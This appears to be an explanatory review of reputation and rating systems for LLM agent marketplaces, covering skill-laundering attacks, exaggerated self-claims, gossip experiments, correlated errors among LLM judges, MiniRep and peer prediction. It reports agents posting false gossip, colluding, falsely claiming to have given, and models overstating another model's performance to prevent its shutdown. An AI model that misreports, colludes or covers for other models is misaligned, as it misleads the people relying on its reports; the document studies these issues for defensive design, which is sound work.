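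### Why the obvious defences fail

Xia and Wang considered several ways to stop the attack:

- *Limiting how many easy tasks count.* The attacker needs only one.
- *Lowering β or capping the borrowed amount.* A smaller weight shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the estimate stays at 1.
- *Borrowing only between skills that the data show to be correlated.* Note-taking and phone skills really are correlated among honest agents, so this rule still lets the attacker borrow.
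- *Flagging agents with perfect easy results and no target results.* This identified every attacker without a false alarm, but it does nothing until the delegator acts on the flag.

The defence that worked was to borrow only for agents with at least one direct result in the target skill, which brought regret back to 0.

It also excludes honest agents that are new to a skill, the ones borrowing could help most. The experiment couldn't measure this drawback because all 14 honest agents had already attempted phone tasks.

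An attacker can get past the rule by attempting one phone task and failing. The failure counts at full weight, so the attacker then needs many easy successes to outweigh it (64 in the AppWorld test). After two failures, 64 were not enough. The formula implies that 128 would have been, since the number needed grows in proportion to the failures, so an attacker has no reason to fail more than once.

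The attacker does even better if it succeeds at its one attempt. Its phone estimate is then 1 without any borrowing, higher than that of an honest agent that averages 0.94 over dozens of tasks. An agent that succeeds at one phone task in five could keep registering new identities until one passes its first task, which would take five identities on average. The rule against borrowing doesn't prevent this, because the formula gives an estimate based on one result the same weight as an estimate based on fifty.

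### Adding imaginary results

To deal with small samples, the Beta formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every newcomer's record. Xia and Wang don't test this as a defence. They compare their own formula to statistical methods that pull uncertain estimates towards an average, but their formula has no starting value to pull towards.

Adding the two imaginary results is a simple change. With β at 0.1, the attacker's phone estimate after one perfect note-taking task becomes (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2), or 0.52.

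| Perfect note-taking tasks | Phone estimate, original formula | With imaginary results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 87 | 1 | 0.91 |

An honest agent that averages 0.94 over 24 phone tasks would score just under 0.91 (ignoring anything it borrows), so the attacker now needs 87 easy tasks to overtake it. Halving β doubles that number, and limiting how many easy tasks count now helps too. A single lucky phone success gives an estimate of 0.67 instead of 1.

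This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An agent may be able to do 87 easy tasks cheaply, perhaps for clients that its owner also controls. The defence is also weakest when honest agents have short records in each skill, which is when borrowing is most useful. For example, an agent with three successes in three phone tasks scores 0.8, and an attacker can beat that with 31 easy tasks. It seems sensible to combine this defence with the rule that requires a direct result. The rule stops attackers that have never tried the skill, and the imaginary results stop one lucky attempt from counting too much.

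None of this would help the importer much. Xia and Wang analyze only tasks that a program can check, and they name translation as one they exclude. A translator could still build a record on restaurant menus and use it to win contracts, but people or other agents would have to rate the menu translations, and those raters could lie.

### Designs that don't borrow

Keeping completely separate records for each skill prevents laundering between skills. AgentReputation (Chishti et al.), the source of the first section's example about debugging and security audits, keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. It gives recent jobs more weight and records any later dispute about a job.

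The score also affects how the marketplace treats the agent. In the example, the debugging specialist has done ten audits that only automated scanners checked, so the system can either reject the specialist or require a larger deposit.

Chishti and colleagues give no scoring formula and ran no experiment. They rank automated tests below expert review, but don't say how many passed tests should count as much as one expert's approval. Someone must also decide how narrow each type of task should be. If "security audit" covers both a short script and a program that manages $10 million, an agent can build its record by auditing only short scripts. Narrower types would prevent this but leave less evidence for each score.

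*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a similar separation of scores for agents that write to a shared memory. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral score of 0.5 when it first writes about medicine. This is close to the launderer's 0.52 in the calculation above, but further coding successes would never raise the agent's medical score.

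*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) separates skills in a PageRank-style score. If one agent hires another for a medical task, mainly the client's medical reputation counts towards the provider's score. In a test with 50 agents in eight fields, fake identities, laundering and rings of mutual votes reduced ranking precision by at most four percentage points, but the pool included only two malicious agents.

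### When agents describe their own skills

If each skill has a separate record, often no candidate will have a record in the skill a delegator needs. Relying on the agents' claims about themselves instead can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten providers, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

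| How the delegator chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 |

The exaggerators claimed higher quality than everyone else, so they won every job. Prakash calls this the *provenance paradox*, in which unverified information about quality makes the choice worse. The effect depends on how many providers exaggerate and by how much. Trusting claims did worse than random choice in only ten of the 36 versions of the simulation, mostly those where at least 30% of providers exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

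Prakash also tried three versions of Claude on ten reasoning tasks. The weakest, which was told to answer in one or two sentences, claimed to be the best. Choosing agents by their claims gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for choosing either at random or by verified quality. This small test therefore shows some harm from false claims but no benefit from verification over random choice.

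To fix this, Prakash proposes labeling each claim with the skill it covers and how it was established, for example through the provider's own statement, observed performance or an outside benchmark. The simulation assumed that verified scores were exactly right. But verification wouldn't stop a launderer, because its note-taking result is genuine and the mistake is using it to predict phone skills.

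Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis (2026), in *Sponsored Discovery Mechanism for the Web of Open Agents*, combined claims with observed results. In their design, from the Brazilian university Unicamp, providers bid for a place in the search results, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

m × (0.25m + 0.20b + 0.15t + 0.40r)

Here m is 0.9 if the agent claims to know the subject and 0.55 if it doesn't, b is its bid, and t is a trust value fixed at 0.5 for every agent. The reputation r depends on accuracy, speed and cost over the last 25 rounds, and an agent earns credit for speed and cost only when its answer is correct. The lower m reduces the whole score of an agent outside its subject, however much it bids.

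They tested the rule with five agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5 Turbo and answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In one version, they replaced an honest agent with a fraudster that claimed to know every subject, started with a high bid and guessed at random. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Scoring rule | All agents honest | With a fraudster |
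|---|---|---|
| Bid only | 43.9% | 36.6% |
| Bid and claimed subject | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| The above, plus trust and reputation | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| The above, with the gate | 46.2% | 43.4% |

Adding the claimed subject to the bid made the fraudster slightly more successful. Reputation was mostly responsible for removing the fraudster, whose wrong answers soon ruined its record. The gate added another 2.2 points by sending more questions to agents that actually knew the subject.

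But the gate also rewards lying. With equal bids of 0.35, an agent with no reputation that claims the subject scores 0.33, while an agent with a reputation of 0.6 that honestly makes no claim scores 0.29. Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis acknowledge that their rule has no defence against whitewashing, or against an agent that is just accurate enough to keep its reputation while claiming subjects it can't handle.

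The system also keeps only one reputation per agent across all subjects. An agent that is good at mathematics could also claim expertise in law, and its results in mathematics would count in full when it competed for law questions.

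## RepuNet and other experiments in which LLM agents judge one another

A scoring formula can only combine the ratings it receives, and in a market of LLM agents, LLMs would write many of those ratings. Sarker and colleagues' negotiating agents rated each other so leniently that a saboteur scored about the same as a newcomer. Other researchers have also had LLM agents judge each other, mostly in games about cooperation.

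### How RepuNet works

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet that has no scoring formula (MAS stands for multi-agent system). Each agent keeps a short written opinion of every peer it knows about, along with a score from −1 to 1. It also keeps an opinion of its own standing. After two agents meet, the following happens:

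1. Each agent's LLM rewrites its opinion and score of the other, based on the old opinion and the meeting.
2. Each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner.
3. Each agent decides whether to gossip about the other, and to whom.
4. A listener rates how credible the gossip is, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then updates its opinion of the absent agent and may cut its tie to that agent.

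Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Their prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. There were three scenarios:

- *Prisoner's dilemma*: two agents each choose to cooperate or cheat. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.
- *Voluntary participation*: agents decide whether to join an energy-saving programme that helps their community but is inconvenient for them. They discuss it in pairs and can change their minds every five rounds.
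- *Investment*: one agent proposes how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, its money doubles, and the first agent then either keeps the agreement or breaks it.

The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Participation | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
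| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The altruists alone can't explain the first row, because 17 of the 20 agents (85%) joined in the participation scenario, including at least seven of the ten self-interested ones. Without RepuNet, most of the altruists stopped cooperating too. When Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation was 95% for both models with RepuNet. Without it, cooperation was 10% for Qwen3 plus and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

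Gossip added only two to four percentage points, about the size of the margins of error. Stored opinions made most of the difference, but it's unclear why. RepuNet's prompts tell agents to judge each other on trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence, and agents without the system never see this list. Reading it might make an agent more cooperative even if the scores contained no information. Shuffling the scores among the agents would test this.

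### Why the gossip was so positive

About 90% of the gossip was positive, and Ren and colleagues conclude that LLM agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. They measured this only in the participation scenario, using a program that classifies the tone of short texts.

One explanation is that the agents had little to complain about. By the end, 85% of them had joined the programme, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. If the agents had discussed everyone equally often, about 15% of their remarks would have been about agents that refused to join. Only 10% of the remarks weren't positive, so at least a third of the remarks about refusers would have been positive. This is a rough estimate because the 85% covers only the last five rounds. The agents may also have talked less about refusers, which would fit the finding that agents with better reputations were gossiped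 about more. Leaving out bad behaviour would also make the reports misleading.

The prompts may have contributed as well. The altruistic agents' descriptions emphasised community and harmony, and the gossip prompt presented sharing a different view with a friend as "effective and constructive". The tone classifier could also have counted polite complaints as positive. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often agents report a refusal with how often they report that someone joined.

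### ALIGN: gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip works without any altruists. They prompted every agent in their system, ALIGN, to maximise its own long-term payoff. In the main game, a donor can pay 1 unit to give a recipient 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents meets only once, so no agent can return a favour directly. After each meeting, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

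Suppose that giving costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and that an agent values each round at γ times the one before. Agents alternate between the two roles. If everyone gives, a donor can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

If the donor refuses and the recipient reports this, nobody helps the donor again and it earns 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. At the usual γ of 0.99, a good reputation is worth about 198 units, but at 0.1 it is worth −0.5.

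This only works if the game has no known end. Otherwise the last donor has no reason to give, so the one before it has no reason to protect its reputation, and so on back to the first round. Even in an endless game, refusing is each agent's best choice if all the agents ignore the gossip.

The table shows how often donors gave. In every column except the third, the prompt described the game as continuing indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds. In the last column, donors could also post messages about their own actions.

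| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip and donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
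| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model in the endless game. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models responded more to incentives than the others. DeepSeek with reasoning always gave when the discount factor γ, the weight placed on future payoffs, was 0.99 and never gave when it was 0.1. GPT-4o mini gave every time even at 0.1, when giving made it worse off. Reputation might therefore keep a strategic provider honest only while the provider expects more business.

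### When the gossip is false

Some agents posted false messages without being told to lie. After one donor refused to give, an agent running on Gemini publicly thanked it for cooperating. An agent running on Qwen falsely accused a donor of refusing to give and advised everyone else to withhold help from it.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always refused to give, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the messages they received with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused. A delegator in a large registry would have much less experience to compare such messages with.

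Cooperation fell further when donors described their own behaviour, from 94% to 15% with LLaMA and from 69% to zero with Qwen. LLaMA donors gave 15% of the time and reported their choice truthfully 15% of the time, which is what would happen if they always claimed to have given. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still works for most models, and cooperation stayed above 70% with five of the eight. But providers in a registry always describe themselves, so the last column may be the most relevant to delegation.

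Ratings also need an agreed meaning. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini agents cooperated 99% of the time if 1 had the shared meaning of approval, but only 20% of the time if the signals were undefined. The ERC-8004 registry has a similar problem because its raters choose their own tags and scales.

Even truthful raters often avoided criticism. In the main game, chat models mostly described refusals in a neutral tone, while reasoning models mostly criticised them. In a second game, where both agents chose at the same time, only 42.6% of reasoning models' messages and 38.2% of chat models' messages about cheating had a negative tone. A delegator can still learn from a neutral message that an agent cheated, but a score based only on tone would lose that information.

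### Willingness and ability

The ALIGN test closest to a real market had six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose whether to offer high- or low-quality goods, and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini, the share rose only from 0% to 13%.

Any seller in this market can deliver high quality by paying for it, and the buyer sees the quality right after the sale. A translator, however, may do its best and still misread a liability clause, and the importer may never notice. The other games also test whether agents choose to cooperate, so they provide little evidence about whether reputations can identify the most capable agent. RepuNet's prompts list competence as something to judge, but none of its three scenarios requires much of it.

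### Models disagree about what deserves a good rating

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to label the potential helper "good" or "bad".

Almost all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Researchers who study cooperation have names for the four main rules:

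| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in simulation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% | GPT-4o, roughly |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% | Gemma 2 27B, partly |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |

The cooperation rates come from a simulated population of 100 people who all use the same rule and tend to copy whichever behaviour is most successful. They share one public opinion of each person. When each person formed a private opinion instead, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgments fell from the highest level to almost zero. Under stern judging, if two observers disagree about whether a recipient is bad, they also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so disagreements spread. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the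 recipient's reputation, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments led to moderate cooperation with both public and private opinions.

GPT-4o's judgments were close to the simple standing norm, but they produced little cooperation even when reputations were public. The model sometimes gave a good label to people who had refused to help a good recipient, which reduced the penalty for selfishness.

Pires and colleagues never mixed raters that used different models, but their results suggest a problem for a shared score. Suppose a translator turns down a client known for not paying. Raters that judge like Claude 3.5 Haiku would mark the translator down, while raters that judge like Llama 3.3 70B would approve. Five ratings of each kind would give the translator a Beta score of 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. If some raters then switched models, the score would change even though the translator had done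 nothing new.

The labels also depended on details that should be irrelevant. The gender and cultural background suggested by people's names influenced nearly all the models, and the situation described influenced them even more. Claude 3.5 Haiku was fairly consistent, but Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were much less consistent. Newer models may judge differently.

A registry could reduce the disagreement by telling raters which rule to use. In a test on a few of the models, adding an instruction to maximise cooperation moved all of them towards image scoring. The registry could also ask raters for facts, such as "refused the job; client had two unpaid bills", and let each delegator interpret them.

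### Rating inflation among people

People are generous raters too. On eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* found that ratings from 1999 were almost always positive. The ratings buyers and sellers gave each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against complaints. In later data, the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth.

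*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which changing how feedback is exchanged made reputations more accurate. But preventing retaliation isn't enough to keep ratings honest. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies an online labour market that reveals both parties' ratings at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's score. The average rating of workers still rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

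Ratings may have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They estimated that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars without being more satisfied. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The platform also asked employers for private ratings. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker at least four stars in public. The platform later began showing future employers averages of the private ratings, without revealing who gave which score. Those ratings immediately started to rise as well. Workers generally couldn't tell who had marked them down, so employers probably gave higher ratings because they didn't want to harm the workers' prospects.

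Consequences for the rated party can affect LLM raters too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes some experiments in which models asked to evaluate another model overstated its performance when a low score would have led to its shutdown.

### What lenient ratings do to a delegator's choice

Suppose one translator does 95% of its jobs well and another does 60% well. Candid clients report every bad job, while lenient clients report only one bad job in ten and rate the others as good. After 20 jobs, the translators' expected Beta scores are:

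| Jobs done well | Candid clients | Lenient clients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.92 |

If all clients are lenient, a delegator that requires a score of 0.8 would accept both translators. The better one still scores slightly higher on average, but chance can easily hide such a small difference. The gap in their success rates reaches twice its typical random error after about ten ratings of each translator when clients are candid, but only after about 140 when they are lenient.

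More ratings don't help if some clients are stricter than others. The worse translator scores 0.92 with lenient clients, while the better one scores 0.91 with candid clients, so a delegator would choose the worse one even though nobody attacked the system. This could happen if the two translators' clients used different models. If most clients were lenient, a majority filter might also remove the candid ones as outliers.

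Mostly positive ratings can still be informative if there are enough of them. *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?* used a model based on eBay data to estimate that a seller's record reveals the seller's type after 65 to 70 ratings. But most rated agents in the ERC-8004 registry have only one rater.

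## Raters that share a model: MiniRep and peer prediction

Most scoring rules treat two raters' reports as two pieces of evidence. This makes sense if the raters form their opinions independently, but many LLM agents run on the same few models, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose ten agents check the same translated contract, and each is right 80% of the time about whether it is good enough to sign. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong on 0.6% of contracts, they tie on 2.6%, and all ten are wrong on about one in ten million. If the agents are copies of one model and make exactly the same mistakes, all ten are wrong on one in five contracts.

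If half of all translations are good, one agent's approval raises the odds that a translation is good to 4 to 1. Ten independent approvals raise the odds to 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to 1, but ten approvals from identical copies leave them at 4 to 1. The Beta formula gives 0.92 in both cases, and a majority filter might remove an eleventh rater that ran on a different model and noticed a problem with the translation.

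Clients in a registry usually rate different jobs, which helps when they share a model. If the model's mistakes depend on the details of each text, ten copies that each check a different contract have ten chances to notice a bad translator. But if the translator gets the same liability clause wrong every time, all ten copies may miss the error.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models fall between these two extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

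votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time and a typical judge only 68%, but nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and those people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

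The pattern also appears on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing raters from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

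p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers read the models' judgments from internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two raters each approve 20% of bad translations, that would reduce the share that both approve from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one rater with another that approves only 10% of bad translations would reduce that share to 6.3%. In the actual tests, mixing families made almost no difference to joint errors, and with one method they rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

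Agreement between different models can still be useful, although a second model adds much less information than a second independent rater would. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), agreement with two larger models from other families was a better sign that a small Qwen model was right than agreement among 100 of its own answers. The same was true for three of the four other models tested.

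### Favouring familiar text

LLM raters also tend to prefer text from models like themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used one judge from each of four model families to compare pairs of answers. Each family's answers got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for the answers' quality, including by human ratings, did not remove the difference.

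Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because they find it easier to predict. Controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

A provider could exploit this by building its agent on the model that most clients use, which might raise its ratings without improving its translations. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered the result of 18.5% of comparisons, so the ranking of two equally skilled translators could depend on which models their clients run.

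### How MiniRep limits copies of a model

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reputation system that limits the influence of agents running on the same model. The system is for multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may discuss and revise their answers, and then have their answers combined into one. MiniRep sets how much each agent's answer counts.

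The researchers considered three kinds of attack:

- *Coordination*: several agents support the same wrong answer, sometimes with different arguments so that they look independent.
- *Reputation milking*: agents with a good record start attacking, either all together or a few at a time.
- *Small corruptions*: an agent works out an honest answer, then changes one arithmetic operation or one limit value.

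MiniRep handles each question in five steps:

1. It estimates the quality of every answer. Most of this estimate (normally 75%) comes from a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. The rest depends mainly on how well the answer agrees with the others, with each underlying model counted once.
2. A second small program looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees.
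3. It adjusts each agent's historical weight for the current answer. An answer with a quality 0.2 below the median loses about 45% of its weight. A flagged answer keeps less than a hundred-thousandth, so a good record can't rescue it.
4. It limits each group of agents that share a model, selects seven of the ten agents, and combines their answers.
5. It updates the agents' records. An agent's recent score falls faster after a bad answer than it rises after a good one, and a flagged agent loses influence for at least three more questions.

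The limit in step 4 says that m agents with the same model can together have at most

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

times the weight of their strongest member. Three equal copies therefore count as 1.11 agents, ten as 1.32 and a hundred as 2.35.

### Results with and without attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on groups of ten agents running various mixes of seven LLMs. The agents answered 100 questions in each of three subjects: competition mathematics, Python programming, and labelling the emotions in short texts. In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were malicious. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MiniRep and seven alternatives. TrueSkill is a rating system for online games, and Babylon is a score from an existing agent project.

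| Method | Maths | Maths, attacked | Programming | Programming, attacked | Emotions | Emotions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 18.5 | 10.7 |
| Majority of a random seven | 56.3 | 43.5 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Running quality average | 54.8 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Beta | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
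| TrueSkill | 51.8 | 48.6 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| Babylon | 54.3 | 52.5 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

MiniRep did best in all three subjects under attack, although its lead in programming was tiny. Beta beat it in the emotion task, though, when partly correct answers earned partial credit. Even simple records gave a lot of protection. In programming, attackers lowered the plain majority's score by 28 points but Beta's by only three.

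MiniRep's largest advantage was in mathematics, and it remained when there were no attackers. This suggests that much of the gain comes from checking each answer before combining them, which none of the alternatives did. The other reputation systems received the checking model's verdict on each question too late to use it for that question. EigenTrust also lacked its main input, because the agents didn't rate each other.

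The experiment didn't test MiniRep without the limit on copies, so we can't tell from it how much that limit contributed. Every agent's record also depended on the same checking model, so the problem of shared errors remains. If that model keeps missing a certain kind of mistake, agents that make it will get good records.

### How would a registry know which model an agent runs?

MiniRep assumes that each agent's model is known. This was true in the experiments because the researchers set up the agents themselves. For real use, they suggest that a registry could list each agent's model. But in a registry like ERC-8004, owners write their own descriptions, so someone with ten copies of one model could declare ten different models and avoid the limit. Clients would rarely catch this, because model-identification tests are hard to use on a finished agent.

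Even truthful declarations would miss some of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. MiniRep would have treated Kohli's nine judges as nine separate groups, although they were worth about two independent votes.

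The limit can also hurt honest raters. If all the agents start with equal weight, a hundred honest agents that use the same popular model count as 2.35 raters, while three dishonest agents that each use a different obscure model count as 3.

### From debate to choosing a provider

MiniRep can compare agents' answers because every agent in a debate answers the same question, but the providers in a registry have done different jobs for different clients. The importer's agent could have several translators work on the same contract and compare the results, but it would have to pay all of them.

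MiniRep's strict limit on copies also makes less sense when clients rate different jobs. A hundred clients with the same model may share its blind spots, but they still saw a hundred separate pieces of work. If a provider missed half its deadlines, their reports would show it, and counting the clients as 2.35 raters would throw away useful evidence.

MiniRep's tests also had conditions that an open registry can't guarantee. The agents kept the same identities throughout, attackers controlled at most three of the ten, and a trained model could help check the answers. So the results are more relevant to a delegator that assembles a small panel to check a finished job than to one choosing among strangers.

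### Peer prediction

A different approach is to pay raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile, even when nobody can check their reports. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's.

Simply paying raters to agree doesn't work. Suppose 80% of translators are careful and satisfy a client nine times out of ten, and the other 20% are careless and do so four times out of ten. Two clients, Ana and Ben, hire the same translator for separate jobs. If Ana is satisfied, the translator is probably careful, and the chance that Ben is satisfied too is 85%. If Ana is dissatisfied, the chance falls to 60%. That is still more than half, so if the system paid Ana for matching Ben's report, she would do better to say "good" after a bad job.

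Peer prediction avoids this by treating Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. If she reports "good", the system records an 85% chance that Ben will report "good", and if she reports "bad", it records 60%. It then pays her with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating their true belief. One such rule pays €1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If Ana reports "bad" and Ben reports "good", the forecast was 0.40 too low, so she gets €1 − 0.40², or €0.84.

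| Ana reports | Ben reports "good" | Ben reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | €0.98 | €0.28 |
| "bad" | €0.84 | €0.64 |

Suppose Ben is honest and Ana had a bad job. If she reports "bad", she expects 0.6 × €0.84 + 0.4 × €0.64, or €0.76. If she lies, she expects 0.6 × €0.98 + 0.4 × €0.28, or €0.70. After a good job, she expects €0.87 for the truth and €0.81 for a lie. The same is true for Ben, so honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by lying if each expects the other to be honest.

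Unfortunately, always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium. If Ben always reports "good", Ana should too, since that earns her €0.98 and reporting "bad" earns €0.84. They then each get €0.98 every time with no effort, while honest raters average only €0.85.

The incentive is also weak. Lying costs Ana only about six cents, so a translator could buy a good report from her for ten cents. To offset a €5 bribe, the payments would have to be 80 times as large, or about €68 per honest rating on average. The system must also know in advance how many translators are careless and how often they disappoint their clients.

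### Making empty agreement worthless

Later versions remove the reward for always giving the same report by comparing raters across many tasks. In the *correlated agreement* mechanism, a rater gains a point when its report matches another rater's report on the same task, and loses a point when its report on one task matches the other rater's report on a different task. Two raters that always say "good" match in both comparisons, so the gain and the loss cancel out. In the example, honest raters agree about the same translator 76% of the time and across different translators 68% of the time, so they gain an average of 0.08 points. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends this mechanism.

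Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a different formula for LLM raters. For each pair of raters, the system counts how often both report "good", both report "bad", or they disagree in either direction. It then calculates

(both "good" × both "bad") − (only A "good" × only B "good")

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 25 translators honestly. On average, they both report "good" for 17 and "bad" for 2, and they disagree three times in each direction. The system multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, which gives 17 × 2 − 3 × 3 = 25. If they both always report "good", it gets 25 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The system repeats the calculation for a separate batch of tasks and multiplies the two results to get the payment.

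These formulas give raters no reward for agreeing without effort, and neither requires knowing the probabilities in advance. But they work poorly when raters agree about something irrelevant.

### Why copies can earn more than honest raters

Suppose Ana and Ben are two copies of the same LLM, and both judge a translator by how polished its English sounds. Each translator's style is the same in every job, so the copies always agree. If they approve of 20 translators and reject 5, Chen and colleagues' formula gives them 20 × 5 − 0 × 0, or 100, compared with 25 for the honest raters. Under correlated agreement, the copies earn 0.32 points each time and the honest raters earn 0.08.

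The copies didn't have to communicate or plan anything. They may even be honest, if the model believes that polished English means an accurate translation. Peer prediction rewards raters for reporting what they believe, but it gives no way to check whether a belief they share is true. Shared leniency, like the favourable gossip among RepuNet's agents, could look like honest agreement in the same way.

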